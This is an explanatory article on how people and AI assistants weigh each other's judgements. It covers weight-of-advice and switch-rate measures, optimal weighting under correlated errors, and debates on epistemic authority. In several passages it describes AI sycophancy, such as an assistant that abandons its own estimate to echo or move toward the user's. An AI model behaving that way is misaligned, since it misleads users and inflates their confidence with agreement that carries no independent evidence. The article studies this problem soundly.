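# Advice-taking and over-agreement when people and AI assistants judge together

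## What a joint judgement task is and how advice-taking is measured

In a joint judgement task, two parties estimate, classify or rank the same things, and at least one of them answers after seeing the other's judgement. Psychologists developed the standard methods in the 1990s with pairs of people. Researchers now apply them to pairs of a person and an AI system, usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Either party can influence the other. A person may adopt an assistant's forecast, and an assistant may drop a correct answer because the person objected.

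Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play the part of a city manager in an estimation task. In one round the players forecast how many applications a municipal grant programme would receive, using information about earlier programmes. Each player typed a forecast, saw a recommended number and then typed a final forecast. The screen attributed the recommendation to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had fixed every number beforehand. Each task had a known outcome, so the researchers could score both forecasts for accuracy.

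Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) used a ranking task in *Annie, Are You Okay?*. They asked 240 people to rank three unnamed pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and then rank them again. The chatbot argued for one of the six possible orders. Because the researchers had picked companies that an investor could defensibly put in any order, the experiment can show how far people moved towards the AI but not whether they were wrong to do so.

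### The judge-advisor system

Both experiments follow a design that Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* to study advice between people. In a judge-advisor system, the advisor gives an opinion and the judge alone decides the final answer. The judge makes an initial judgement, sees the advice, and then gives a final judgement, which may repeat the first.

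In the basic version, the advisor makes an estimate independently, and the judge sees only the number, not the reasons for it. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. In the second phase, each student saw their earlier estimate (1905 in Yaniv's sample question) and the estimate of "advisor K" (1830), then gave a final estimate. Yaniv paid a small bonus for every final estimate with a smaller than average error, so the students had a reason to use the advice well.

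Giving the judge only a number as advice is useful because it limits the possible reasons for a change between the two answers. With no argument to assess and no advisor in the room, the change must come from the number, the judge's beliefs about its source, or second thoughts the judge would have had anyway. Only a comparison group that answers twice without advice can isolate the second thoughts, and Liu and Sinchaisri, for example, did not run one.

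### Four arrangements of person and AI

Either the person or the AI can be the judge, and the judge may or may not have committed to an answer before receiving advice. Most experiments on people and AI use one of four arrangements.

In the arrangement closest to the original, a person answers, sees AI advice and then answers again. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people short profiles and asked them to predict whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend within two years, or would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Participants then read the predictions of one, three or five AIs and decided again. The researchers had recorded the first answers, so they could see which ones changed.

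Often, though, a person answers only after seeing the AI's answer. Rahman and colleagues note that most research on AI-assisted decisions works this way, with the AI offering a prediction that the user accepts or overrides. It also resembles ordinary chatbot use, since few people write down their own estimate before asking. Without an initial judgement, researchers can't directly measure how far the advice shifted someone's answer. They can instead compare the answers with those of people who worked alone, or plant errors in the advice and check whether they appear in the answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted errors in the advice of a model that people consulted while ranking equipment for survival on the moon or in the desert. The researchers moved some items away from their proper places but left alone those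 that pilot participants had already ranked about right, because an error there would have made it obvious that the model was wrong. When a planted error appears in someone's list, it probably came from the model, but people also misplace some of these items on their own.

When a user states a view before the AI answers, the user becomes the adviser. A user who writes "I'd guess about 100, what do you think?" has given the model advice, whether or not they meant to. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) showed models unanimous earlier answers attributed to friends, experts or other language models. A second experiment showed them conflicting answers, one attributed to a human and the other to a model. The aim was to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source.

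Sycophancy is a model's excessive agreement with the user's stated or implied views. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which an over-agreeable model reinforces what the user already believed and so discourages the user from checking it. But a model should give up a wrong answer when the user supplies the right one, so judging whether agreement is sycophantic requires some account of how much agreement the evidence warranted.

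In the last kind of task, an AI answers a question, is challenged and can revise its answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) used two-choice questions about latitude. The model saw an earlier answer, was given the answer and stated accuracy of another model, and could then change the earlier answer. The stated accuracy, which a user who types "are you sure?" doesn't provide, lets the researchers calculate how far the model's confidence should move and compare that with how far it did move.

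Real conversations mix these arrangements. The chatbot in the stock experiment received each participant's ranking and reasons before it began to argue, so an ordinary assistant could have moved towards the participant's view while the participant moved towards its view. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by assigning the chatbot's ranking in advance, independently of the participant's, so that only the participant could change position.

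### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a judge first says 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130. The judge has moved 30 out of a possible 60, a weight of 0.5. Staying at 100 would give 0, and adopting 160 would give 1. The formula also works downwards: a student who went from 1905 to 1890 after seeing 1830 would have moved 15 years out of 75, a weight of 0.2. Rearranged, it reads

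final = w × advice + (1 − w) × initial

so the measure treats the final answer as a weighted average of the two opinions. A weight of 0.5 gives the two an equal say, which is not the same as being correct. The best weight depends on how accurate each party is, as Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, show.

The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is then zero. In *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, a study of contestants on a Norwegian television game show, Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) had to drop three of their 147 cases for this reason. Dropping three cases hardly affects an average, but it excludes the cases in which the advisor confirmed what the judge already thought. In six experiments reported in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*,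 Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that the closer the advice was to the initial estimate, the more it raised judges' confidence in their final estimate, even when they had not changed the estimate itself. Advice can therefore influence a judge even when its measured weight is zero or undefined.

The weight can also mislead when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the initial estimate is 100, the advice 102 and the final answer 105, the weight is 2.5, which makes a small adjustment look like a large overreaction. Researchers commonly discard cases with small gaps, truncate the weight to the range from 0 to 1, or do both. Truncation records a judge who moved from 100 to 85 after seeing advice of 160 as having ignored the advice, when the judge moved away from it. It records a judge who overshot to 190 as having adopted the advice exactly. Such cases seem to be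 uncommon with human judges. In Yaniv's first study, more than 95% of final estimates lay between the initial estimate and the advice. Løhre and Halkjelsvik truncated ten values out of 144, six above 1 and four below 0, though the four would matter most in a study of whether people move away from advice.

An average weight can also fail to describe any individual judge. If half the judges ignore the advice and half adopt it outright, the mean is 0.5 even though no one has compromised. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model advice-taking with this possibility in mind. In their model, the judge first chooses whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and picks a weight in between only after choosing to compromise. The game-show contestants fit this model fairly well. They rejected the advice entirely in 12% of cases, adopted it entirely in 22%, and landed near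 the midpoint in another 22%.

The result depends on how researchers combine the individual cases. For rounds with a single source of advice, Liu and Sinchaisri summarise the same forecasts in two ways. In the first, they fit a single weight to all rounds by least squares. In the second, they calculate the ratio for each round, leave out rounds with gaps below five units, truncate the ratios and average them.

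| Source named on screen | Single fitted weight | Average of ratios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

People relied on the city's AI most by the first summary and least by the second. This can happen because the least-squares weight is an average of the individual ratios that weights each round by the square of its gap. Suppose a judge ignores advice 10 units away and moves 80 units towards advice 100 units away. The two ratios are 0 and 0.8, so their plain average is 0.4, but the fitted weight is 8,000/10,100, or about 0.79. Both figures are valid, but the plain average describes the typical round, while the fitted weight mainly reflects the rounds with the largest gaps. The confidence intervals around the three fitted weights overlap so heavily that the order of the sources probably means little. Even so,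 comparing weights across studies is unsafe without knowing which summary each study used. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose replacing the ratio with a regression that estimates the weights directly.

### Yes/no answers and rankings

A yes/no answer cannot move part of the way, so researchers count switches. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the judge changes to the advisor's answer. It differs from the agreement rate, the share of all final answers that match the advisor's, and the two can come apart badly. Imagine 100 questions on which a person and an AI agree 70 times at the outset. If the person gives way on 15 of the other 30, the switch rate is 50% and final agreement is 85%. A second person who agreed with the AI on 85 questions from the start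 and never gave way also ends at 85%, with a switch rate of zero. As long as nobody abandons an answer that both parties shared,

final agreement = initial agreement + (1 − initial agreement) × switch rate

Tsuchiya and Baba encountered this problem in their reoffending task. Average agreement with the AI (or with the majority, where there were several) rose from 0.80 for people with one AI to 0.85 for people with five. The switch rate rose from 0.33 to 0.40, but the difference was not statistically significant with fewer than 30 people in each group, and they concluded that reliance had not increased. Working backwards through the formula suggests that first answers already matched the AI roughly 70% of the time with one AI and 75% with five. That would account for much of the rise in agreement, though people with five AIs may also have deferred somewhat more.

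The switch rate has a limitation too, because it misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer. A person who goes from near certainty to about 50% confidence but keeps the same answer has responded strongly to the advice, yet still counts as unmoved. Tsuchiya and Baba asked for a confidence rating before and after the advice, which catches some of these changes.

Comparing ordered lists requires a distance between rankings, and Rahman and colleagues use two. The Spearman footrule adds up how many places each item moves between the two lists. The Kendall distance counts the pairs of items whose order differs between the lists. Between A-B-C and B-A-C, the footrule distance is 2, because two items each move one place, and the Kendall distance is 1, because only one pair changes order. B-C-A and C-B-A are both at a footrule distance of 4 from A-B-C, but their Kendall distances from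 it are 2 and 3.

Dividing the reduction in footrule distance by the initial distance gives a counterpart to the weight of advice. Someone who starts at B-A-C, hears the AI argue for A-B-C and adopts that order has gone from a distance of 2 to 0, a score of 1. Like the weight of advice, this measure is undefined for anyone who agreed with the AI from the start. It is also coarse with only three items. If the same person had ended at A-C-B, A would have moved to the top, as the AI urged, but C would also have overtaken B, so the distance would still be 2 and the score 0. Longer lists give finer gradations, and where a good expert ranking exists, scoring against it can add a measure of accuracy.

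### What agreement leaves open

When one party ends up closer to the other, these measures help determine whether it showed sound deference, meaning it moved as far as the evidence available at the time warranted, or just adopted the other's mistake. The final answers are seldom enough to tell which happened.

Suppose a person and an assistant both end up forecasting 400 grant applications. They may have reached that number independently from the same figures. The person may have started at 300 and, knowing that the assistant had a good record, moved as far as that record justified. Or 400 may have been an anchor, a number that draws later estimates towards it even when it carries no information. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß review anchoring and advice-taking together in *Assimilation to External Cues* because both draw an estimate towards an outside value, and the two look alike on a chart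 of first and final answers.

A wish to fit in can produce the same 400. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, going along because the others are probably right, from normative conformity, going along to be accepted or avoid friction. One of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants wrote about an AI majority, "I felt I had to go along". They also found that people who felt more pressure from a panel of five AIs switched more often in the reoffending task. This is weak evidence because it is one of only three clear correlations among the eighteen they tested, but it suggests that people can also want to fit in with AI advisors.

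Both parties may also be wrong in the same direction. On the Norwegian show, contestants and advisors made their estimates separately under a 30-second limit, yet they erred in the same direction in 117 of 147 cases. If both overestimate how far a cow walks in a day, for example, each will find the other's estimate reassuring.

Recording an initial judgement rules out the possibility that the person and the advisor reached the same answer independently, but it rules out little else. In the stock experiment, 35.0% of participants changed their ranking when the chatbot argued in general terms, and 59.2% did when it tied the same facts to their age, income and values. The evidence about the companies was the same in both conditions, so something else moved the additional people. The measured shift doesn't show whether they over-agreed, meaning that they moved further than the advisor's reliability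 warranted. There was no correct ranking, and a reminder that one is near retirement may be a good reason to prefer the safer company.

The hardest case for all of these measures is a sycophantic assistant talking to someone who has already given an estimate. For example, the user says 400, and the assistant, which would otherwise have said 300, also says 400. Because the two answers match, the user's weight of advice is undefined and the switch rate excludes the exchange, while the agreement rate counts it as a success. The user has probably also become more confident. Detecting the sycophancy would require knowing what the assistant would have answered if the user had not given an estimate.

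## How much weight advice deserves

Over-agreement means moving further toward advice than one should, so identifying it requires a standard for how far to move. For numerical estimates, the right distance depends mainly on how accurate the judge and the adviser are and how often they make the same mistakes. The simplest calculation assumes that both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions. It also assumes that their errors are independent, so that knowing one's error doesn't help predict the other's. Under these assumptions, each one's accuracy can be measured by its error variance, which is the average of its squared errors.

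### Two independent estimates

Call the judge's error variance J and the advisor's A. If the judge puts weight w on the advice, the final estimate has an error variance of

w² × A + (1 − w)² × J

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when w × A = (1 − w) × J. Rearranging gives

best weight of advice = J / (J + A)

With error variances of 3 for the judge and 1 for the advisor, the best weight on the advice is 0.75. A judge who starts at 100 and receives advice of 160 should settle on 145. The final estimate has an error variance of 0.75, lower than the advisor's 1, so including the judge's noisier estimate still improves accuracy. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces this method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of economic forecasts. Bednarik and Schultze reach the same formula for a judge and an advisor by asking which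 true value would make the two estimates most likely, assuming normally distributed errors.

Error variance is the square of typical error, so the best weight for advice rises quickly as the advisor improves. A judge whose typical error is twice the advisor's has four times the error variance and should give the advice a weight of 0.8. If the judge's typical error is three times the advisor's, the best weight is 0.9.

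Small departures from the best weight add little error. In the example, weights of 0.6 and 0.9 both produce an error variance of 0.84, compared with the lowest possible 0.75. People often give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, a habit called egocentric discounting, but even a weight of 0.3 would cut the judge's error variance from 3 to 1.56.

Giving advice too much weight can do more damage when the advisor is less accurate than the judge. On average, the final estimate is better than the initial one at any weight between zero and twice the best weight, so a judge can over-agree and still become more accurate. If the advisor's error variance is three times the judge's, the best weight is 0.25. A judge who splits the difference then gains nothing on average, and one who moves further does worse than if they had ignored the advice. If the advisor is at least as accurate as the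 judge, even adopting the advice outright does no harm on average.

### Averaging, choosing and misjudged ability

Few judges know anyone's error variance. In *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, Soll and Larrick (2009) compared two strategies that require less knowledge: averaging the two estimates and choosing the one that seems more accurate. Bednarik and Schultze explain that the resulting PAR model is named for the probability that the judge can tell who is better (P), the difference in ability (A), and the redundancy of the two parties' information (R).

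Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions about combining opinions*, use the term bracketing for cases in which the two estimates fall on either side of the truth. Suppose the estimates are 100 and 160 and the true value is 150. The individual errors are 50 and 10, an average of 30, but the midpoint of 130 is off by only 20. If the true value is 200, both estimates are too low, and the midpoint's error of 70 equals the average of the individual errors. The midpoint's error is never larger than that average, though it can be larger than the error of the better estimate.

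Soll and Larrick concluded that averaging is the better strategy in most situations. Choosing is better when the difference in ability is large and easy to spot, and its advantage grows if both parties share a systematic bias, which averaging can't remove. Their model uses absolute errors, but a calculation with squared errors shows how hard it is for choosing to do better. If the judge's error variance is 9 and the advisor's is 1, averaging gives an error variance of 2.5. Choosing does better only if the judge picks the right party more than 81% of the time, even though the judge's typical error is three times the advisor's.

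A judge who knew the ratio of the error variances could switch between averaging the two estimates and choosing the more accurate one. If J and A are the judge's and advisor's error variances, averaging gives an error variance of (J + A) / 4, which equals A when J is three times A. Bednarik and Schultze therefore put the switching point at a ratio of three. Averaging is better below that ratio, and choosing the more accurate estimate, whether the judge's or the advisor's, is better above it. Because this is a ratio of variances, the less accurate party's typical error needs to be only about 1.7 times the other's to reach the threshold. Weighting the estimates by the true ratio still beats both strategies on either side of the threshold.

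The ranking changes when the judge gets the ratio wrong, which is the case Bednarik and Schultze mainly investigate. Suppose the judge and advisor are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1, but the judge believes the advisor's variance is 0.25. The perceived ratio of four is past the threshold, so a judge who follows the switching rule adopts the advice and ends with an error variance of 1. Weighting by the mistaken ratio puts 0.8 on the advice, but it limits the damage by keeping 0.2 on the judge's own estimate, and the error variance is 0.68. Plain averaging would have given 0.5.

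Choosing the better estimate beats weighting the two if the judge knows who is better but badly underestimates the gap. If the judge's error variance is 20 and the advisor's is 1, but the judge thinks the ratio is only 1.1, weighting is close to simple averaging and leaves an error variance of about 4.8, compared with 1 for adopting the advice. This could easily happen to someone who thinks an excellent forecasting system is only slightly better than their own guess.

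Moderate misjudgements matter much less. Bednarik and Schultze describe a judge whose error is 50% larger than the advisor's. If this means the typical error, the best weight for the advice is 0.69. A judge who misjudged the ratio of variances by half in either direction would give the advice a weight of 0.53 or 0.77, and both are better than averaging.

When there are many forecasts to combine, estimating their weights can add more error than the weighting removes. Wang and colleagues describe a "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averages often outperform weighting schemes that should be better in theory. In the M4 forecasting competition, a plain average of forecasts came third for yearly data. Bednarik and Schultze expect less trouble with a single advisor because the judge has only one ratio to estimate. But estimating even one ratio takes a fair amount of data. If two equally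 accurate parties each have ten scored answers, with independent and normally distributed errors, one party's observed error variance will be more than three times the other's about one time in ten.

### When both parties make the same mistakes

A person and an assistant who have read the same documents probably don't make independent judgments. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Soll says that bracketing, where estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, requires people with different perspectives, information and training. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely bracket the truth because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information.

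The general formula needs one more quantity, the covariance C, which equals the correlation between the two parties' errors multiplied by the square root of J × A:

best weight of advice = (J − C) / (J + A − 2C)

Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives this formula for combining measurements from different physics experiments, along with the error variance of the result. With variances of 3 for the judge and 1 for the advisor, it produces these values:

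| Correlation between errors | Best weight of advice | Error variance of final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.31 | 0.88 |

When the judge's and adviser's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the judge should move 94% of the way to the advice. Compared with adopting the advice completely, this lowers the error variance only from 1 to 0.99, so the judge's own estimate adds almost nothing. Shared errors thus shift weight towards the more accurate party. If the judge were the more accurate one, the same correlation would reduce the weight of the advice from 0.25 to 0.06.

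When the two parties are equally accurate, the best weight on advice is one half whatever the correlation between their errors, but averaging helps less as that correlation rises. On the Norwegian game show, contestants and advisors erred in the same direction in about 80% of cases. If their errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero, this would imply a correlation of about 0.8, and averaging two equally accurate estimates would reduce the error variance by only 10%. Some of the agreement probably came from shared bias, which averaging wouldn't reduce.

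A weight above 1 moves the judge's final estimate past the advice, which can make sense when the adviser has already shifted the advice toward the judge's first estimate. Suppose an assistant would estimate 160 on its own, but hears the user say 100 and reports the midpoint, 130. If the error variance is 3 for the user's estimate and 1 for the assistant's own estimate, the best final estimate is 145. The user reaches it by giving the reported 130 a weight of 1.5, which undoes the assistant's compromise.

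In this example, checking the assistant's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the compromised reports also have an error variance of 1. A user who mistook them for independent estimates and gave them a weight of 0.75 would end up with an error variance of about 1.3, which is worse than the 1 they would get by adopting the assistant's number.

Weights above 1 are risky. Lista warns that in this range the uncertainty of the result depends strongly on the correlation between the errors, so the judge needs to know that correlation accurately. If the errors were independent, a judge who used the weight of 1.31 would have an error variance of about 2, compared with 1 for the advice alone. Without good evidence about the correlation, it is safer to stop at the advisor's number, a weight of 1.

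### Yes/no answers

For questions with two possible answers, advice changes the judge's confidence rather than an estimate. Take a judge who is 80% confident and a source that is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. Over 100 such questions, the judge is right on 80, and the source wrongly disagrees on 24 of those. The judge is wrong on the other 20, and the source correctly disagrees on 14 of those. The judge is therefore right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, so confidence should fall from 80% to about 63% when the source disagrees.

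Bayes' rule gives the same result through odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × (1 − source's accuracy) / source's accuracy

Suppose a judge is 80% confident in an answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Multiplying the odds by 0.3/0.7 gives about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. If the source agrees, the judge multiplies by 0.7/0.3 instead and ends at about 90%. The judge should change answers only when the source's accuracy exceeds the judge's own confidence, so this judge should keep the original answer but be much less sure of it.

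A second dissenting source with the same accuracy would lower the judge's confidence from 63% to about 42%, enough to switch answers, provided the two sources err independently. If the second source copied the first, the judge should stay at 63%. If it copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, the figure is about 57%. Two chatbots that give the same answer may count as anywhere between one and two sources, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

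Advice also deserves less weight when the source tends to make the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose the source is still right 70% of the time overall, but correctly answers only 8 of those 20 questions the judge gets wrong, instead of 14. Agreement should then raise the judge's confidence from 80% to only 84%, instead of 90%. Disagreement should lower it to only 69%, because the source is less likely to catch the judge's mistakes.

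The weight advice deserves can depend on whether it is independent of what the recipient already knows, as well as on how accurate the source is. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy patients are far more common. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI's flag just repeated the doctor's, the probability would stay at 6.5%, and a doctor who mistook the repetition for confirmation could start treating a patient who is probably healthy.

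### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating sources as independent when they share evidence. Amin and colleagues model it mathematically. In their model, a person and an AI draw on a common pool of clues about an unknown quantity, and each sees some of the clues and averages them. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person had already seen. The person knows how accurate both parties are and has a prior expectation, such as the usual number of applications for a grant, but wrongly assumes that no clues overlap.

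Double-counting is harmful here because it takes weight away from the prior expectation. Suppose the prior is exactly as informative as the person's clues, so the person should give the two equal weight, for an expected squared error of 0.5 in the model's units. An AI that has seen exactly the same clues then reports the same estimate. If the person counts that evidence twice, the prior gets only a third of the weight and the expected squared error rises by 11%, to about 0.56, even though nothing was wrong with the advice.

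When the AI has some new clues and some that repeat the person's, Amin and colleagues prove that its advice helps however weak the AI is, provided that less than half of its clues are repeats. If more than half are repeats, advice from a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and the AI must be accurate enough for its new information to outweigh the double-counting. For example, if two thirds are repeats and the prior is again as informative as the person's own clues, the advice starts to help once the AI's precision (one divided by its error variance) reaches 0.67 times the person's. From there until the AI's precision reaches about 1.11 times the person's, the advised person is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Above that, the AI is more accurate by itself.

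In this example, when the overlap is above 0.75, the most accurate option is always either the person alone or the AI alone. Better models won't necessarily reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that if an AI keeps drawing clues at random from the same pool, new and repeated clues arrive in roughly constant proportions. Giving it access to other kinds of evidence, such as a new sensor, can change those proportions. They also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

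In the model, an improving AI eventually does better alone than with a person who keeps neglecting the overlap. That result depends on how the person is assumed to behave. A person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, and a person who discounts advice would double-count less than the person in the model. Because the result is mathematical, someone would have to measure whether a particular workplace falls in the harmful range.

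### Replacing one's own judgement or weighing it

All these calculations treat advice as evidence to combine with the judge's own. Some philosophers think a recognised authority deserves more deference than that. Joseph Raz argued that a political authority's directive should pre-empt a person's own reasons, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. On her view, someone who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and stop using their own reasons to settle the matter, even though they still have those reasons. They are justified in doing this when they conscientiously judge that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working things out alone. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on her book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski thinks that even thermometers and GPS systems are authorities in this sense.

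Raz's main argument, based on track records, is that I would do better never to overrule an authority I know makes fewer mistakes than I do. If I give its view only some extra weight and sometimes overrule it, my error rate falls to the authority's where I follow it but stays at my own higher rate where I overrule it. Lackey (2018) quotes this argument at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before rejecting it.

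When people disagree with a more reliable authority, they are right less often than their overall accuracy suggests. If a person is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and an authority 90%, with independent errors, the person is right in only about 21% of their disagreements. Zagzebski adds an example about predicting whether a light will flash red or green when it flashes green 75% of the time. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, which would make them right only 62.5% of the time.

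Lackey replies that following an authority every time doesn't require setting one's own reasons aside. A person could weigh everything and find that the authority's view always outweighs the rest, which would produce the same track record. She also argues that some policies would do better than always following the authority, such as following it except when one knows, or is certain, that it is wrong.

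Whether certainty helps depends on how often the person is right when certain. Suppose the person overrules the authority, who is right 90% of the time, only when 95% certain. If the person is right in 95% of such cases, overruling is correct in about 68% of the disagreements. If certainty doesn't make the person more accurate, and they are right in their usual 70% of those cases, overruling is correct in only 21%. Raz assumes that there is "no other relevant information available", but a well-founded sense of when one is right is such information. Lackey also quotes Paulina Sliwa's worry that a person with biased judgement may weigh advice in a biased way too. This is a good reason to defer more on subjects where one's confidence has proved unreliable.

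Outrageous advice is a harder problem for replacement. Zagzebski accepts that if a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, the instruction can defeat the patient's belief that the doctor is an authority. But Lackey points out that the patient can recognise the instruction as outrageous only by comparing it with other things they know about pills, which is itself a way of weighing the advice. Replacement also gives the patient no way to choose between two authorities who disagree.

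*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that replacing a person's own reasons with an authority's view has especially problematic results when the person and the authority already share a belief. In Bayesian terms, a person who is 95% confident and hears an independent authority with 90% accuracy agree should become more than 99% confident. Replacement would lower their confidence to 90%. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, objects that people who have good reasons for a belief but don't use them lose their justification for holding it. She proposes instead that a person can base the belief on their own reasons as well as the authority's.

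Lackey instead proposes treating experts as advisors, much as a jury treats expert witnesses. She would evaluate them partly by how well they explain the subject and answer questions, which a layperson can assess even when experts disagree. But under the weight formulas, advice gets more weight only for being accurate and adding new information. A clear explanation helps if it lets the judge check the reasoning, but fluency alone is poor evidence of accuracy, especially in a language model that can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

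The formulas sometimes come close to replacing the judge's estimate with the advisor's. If the judge's typical error is ten times the advisor's, the best weight on the advice is 0.99. With a smaller gap, the weight can still reach 1 if the advisor already has all of the judge's evidence. This happens in the clue model of Amin and colleagues when the AI has all of the person's clues and there is no prior expectation to consider, so the person's estimate adds nothing. With error variances of 3 for the judge and 1 for the advisor, this case corresponds to the correlation of 0.58 in the table. A city manager who has read only the programme data that the AI also read is in roughly this position. A manager who also knows that a local newspaper is about to advertise the grant has something to add, even if the AI is a much better forecaster.

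For yes/no questions, when the source's accuracy exceeds the judge's confidence, weighing the source's advice against the judge's own view gives the same answer as replacing that view with the advice. The two approaches then differ only in how confident the judge should be afterwards.

The calculations rely on assumptions that users of AI systems can rarely check. They require knowing how accurate both parties are on the kind of question at hand, since a good record in arithmetic is little evidence of skill at grant forecasts. The numerical formulas also assume that the estimates are unbiased and the weights sum to one, as *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) restates for the Bates and Granger method. If both parties tend to be 20 too high, any compromise between them will tend to be 20 too high. The formulas minimise squared error, so they may give the wrong weight where guessing too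 low does far more harm than guessing too high. For yes/no answers, the judge's stated confidence must match how often the judge is right.

Estimating any of these quantities requires a record of what both parties thought before they influenced each other. A judge who always adopts the advice without first forming a view leaves no such record. Lackey makes the related point that people who rely entirely on an authority have little evidence of their own if they later lose faith in it.

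## How people weigh advice from other people and from AI

People usually move less than halfway towards advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of advice of 0.39. Its search for studies ended in early 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, so the figure mostly describes advice from other people.

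The 95% confidence interval for the average weight people give advice runs from 0.37 to 0.42, but individual results vary far more. The variances that Bailey and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.16, which would put most results between 0.07 and 0.71. For example, students estimating rental prices gave advice a weight of 0.43, while three experiments on forecasting coffee sales produced weights from 0.51 to 0.68.

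The description of the advisor made the clearest difference. Judges gave a weight of 0.32 to advisors who sounded less reliable (such as novices), 0.37 to those described neutrally (usually as another participant), and 0.48 to those who sounded better informed (such as experts). The gap between novices and neutral advisors is uncertain. Bailey and colleagues treat the two weights as equal in their discussion, but their statistical model shows a difference (p = 0.037). The weight for experts may be too high, since a standard correction for unpublished studies lowers it to 0.41.

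When nothing suggested how good the advice was, people also gave it more weight on uncertain or subjective questions, such as sales forecasts and ratings of doctors (0.55), than on questions with one definite answer, such as the distance between two cities (0.35). They may trust their own first answers less on uncertain questions, and they may feel that a rating is partly a matter of what others think.

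Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age, gender or national culture. However, only one of their studies tested adults over 65, who gave advice on rental prices a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for students. Bailey and colleagues also conclude that people respond to how accurate an advisor sounds, but not to how accurate the advice is. The evidence for this is weak, because they could code actual accuracy for only 35% of the results and left it out of their combined model. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) cites earlier work in which people could tell very good advice from very bad advice without any information about its quality, probably because very bad advice looks implausible.

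### When a low weight is a mistake

Bednarik and Schultze point out that 0.5 is the right standard for the average weight on advice only when the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, though researchers often count anything below 0.5 as egocentric discounting. For independent, unbiased estimates, a weight of 0.32 is ideal if the advisor's typical error is about one and a half times the judge's, which is plausible for a novice. A weight of 0.48 is ideal only if the advisor is slightly less accurate than the judge, which would be odd for an expert. So relative to the ideal weight, people may discount experts more than novices, even though they give experts more weight.

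Neutral advisors are usually other participants. If they come from the same pool as the judges, each advisor is as likely to be more accurate than the judge as less accurate. The best weight to give the advice then varies from pair to pair but averages 0.5. An average weight of 0.37 is therefore too low for the group, even though many of the judges who gave a low weight were right to do so.

Some of the advice in the expert category was the average of several people's estimates, which deserves more than half the weight. If the judge and four other people are equally accurate and make independent estimates, each estimate should count for a fifth of the answer, so the four people's average should get a weight of 0.8. In *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, Mannes (2009) found that people rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones. But Løhre and Halkjelsvik note of this work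 that people increased the weight they gave to a group's advice too little as the group grew.

Discounting is also less universal than laboratory results suggest. On the Norwegian game show, contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58. They were playing for up to about $10,000, had chosen when to ask for help, and often faced their advisors in the studio. Any of these differences from the laboratory could explain the higher weight. Løhre and Halkjelsvik detected no difference in the weight given to advice from family, celebrities and the average viewer in the contestant's home town, even though that average was usually based on hundreds or thousands of people. Contestants who had won more of the earlier rounds gave advice less weight.

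### Why people favour their own estimates

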